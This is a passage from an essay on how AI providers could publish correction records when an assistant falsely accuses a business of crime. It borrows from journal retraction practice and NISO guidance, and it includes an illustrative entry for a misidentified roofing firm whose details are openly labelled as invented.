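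Dates matter for the reason shown by Gracia's test, and because outsiders need them to judge how quickly a provider acts. The provider should give the period in which it knows the system made the claim, the day it first received a complaint and the day of the repair. Journals tend to leave out when they learned of an error, and providers shouldn't follow their example.

The entry should name the affected products and model versions, so that companies that have built on the same model know to check their own products. It should also describe the repair and give the latest test result, since "we have fixed this" could mean anything from adding a word filter to correcting a source. Classifying causes under a short list of standard categories, such as invented, misread and outdated, would let researchers count errors of each kind. NISO considered a standard list of reasons for retractions but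 left it for later work because publishers would first have to agree on one.

Finally, the entry needs a machine-readable label with the status, the date and the subject's identifier. The provider could offer all the labels in one file for other AI companies, search engines and dataset builders to download. It should also send the relevant entry to anyone known to hold a copy of the claim, as NISO asks publishers to notify the databases that received a retracted paper.

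Some complaints will take time to check. Journals can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem before the editors decide whether to retract. A provider could similarly mark a claim as disputed. It would have to do this sparingly, because people who really were convicted of a crime could ask for the same mark. When the claim's status changes, the provider should add a dated update and leave the earlier version visible, in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

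### A public list of false accusations

The strongest reason not to publish such a record is that it would repeat every accusation it corrects. Anyone could search it for a neighbour's name. The warehouse experiments showed that people who read only a correction can pick up the false idea from it. An assistant might retrieve the roofing firm's entry and tell customers that the firm "has been linked to fraud".

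A correction can describe an error without repeating it. In his article, Thelwall prints a fictitious retraction notice that a model had written but blanks out the paper's title, to avoid suggesting that a journal had retracted it. Readers still learn what kind of error the model made. NISO's rules for removing a paper are similar. In rare cases, such as when a paper threatens someone's privacy, the publisher takes down the text but keeps the title, authors and date, with a statement explaining the removal.

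For the roofing firm, an entry without the name might read:

> Between February and May 2026, this assistant falsely told some users that a building company had faced criminal prosecution. It had confused the company with another one. We have repaired the system and written to the users we could identify. We are withholding the company's name at its request.

A regulator or researcher could learn a good deal from an entry that omits the bank's name. But it wouldn't help the bank counter the rumour, and no other AI system could use it to recognise the claim. Omitting the name keeps new readers from linking the rumour to the bank, but it also makes the entry useless to most people who have already heard the rumour.

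The other reply is to let the firm's owner choose. If few people have heard the rumour, she may prefer the unnamed entry and a private letter from the provider that she can show to the bank. If the claim has spread widely on local forums, she may want her firm's name on a page that customers can find. She should be able to change her mind, because the rumour can grow after the provider publishes the unnamed version. She could also agree to a page that ordinary search engines don't list, with its address given only to people who ask about the claim, although it might not stay obscure.

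None of this applies to a wrong medicine dose, which the provider can publish in full.

NISO also warns that if legal restrictions keep some information out of a retraction notice, people and software may take the omission to mean that there was no problem. Readers could likewise assume that an accusation is true because it isn't on the provider's list. The record should state that it covers only errors the provider has confirmed and agreed to publish.

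### An entry for the roofing firm

Suppose the owner agrees to a named entry. All the dates and numbers below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Correction | It is false that [firm], company number [number], was prosecuted for fraud. Nobody has prosecuted the firm or its directors. |
| Status | Confirmed false, 4 May 2026 |
| When the assistant made the claim | 1 February to 1 May 2026, and possibly earlier |
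| First complaint | 1 May 2026, from the firm |
| Product | [assistant], model version [version], with and without web search |
| Cause | Misread source: the assistant confused the firm with another company in an accurate newspaper report. In a few answers it used no source. |
| Evidence | Company register and court records, checked on 4 May 2026 |
| Repair | Filter added on 2 May. Source labelled and instructions changed by 8 May. |
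| Test after repair, filter off | No false claims in 400 answers on 9 May. The true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. |
| People affected | About 240, of whom we identified and wrote to 173 |
| Label for software | status: false; category: criminal accusation; subject: [number]; date: 2026-05-04 |
| Updates | None |

The first row would still make sense if an assistant retrieved it alone. It doesn't name the company that was prosecuted, because its customers can read the newspaper report and the provider has no reason to spread that report further. The row on people affected shows the bank roughly how widely the claim spread, and offers some reassurance to anyone who received the claim but no notice that they weren't the only one.

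After publishing the entry, the provider should ask the assistant its test questions again with web search on. If the assistant has started to mention a fraud case when asked about prices or opening hours, even to deny it, it is probably finding the new page. The provider could then stop its own system from retrieving the page unless a user asks about the accusation, but it would have to ask other companies to do the same.
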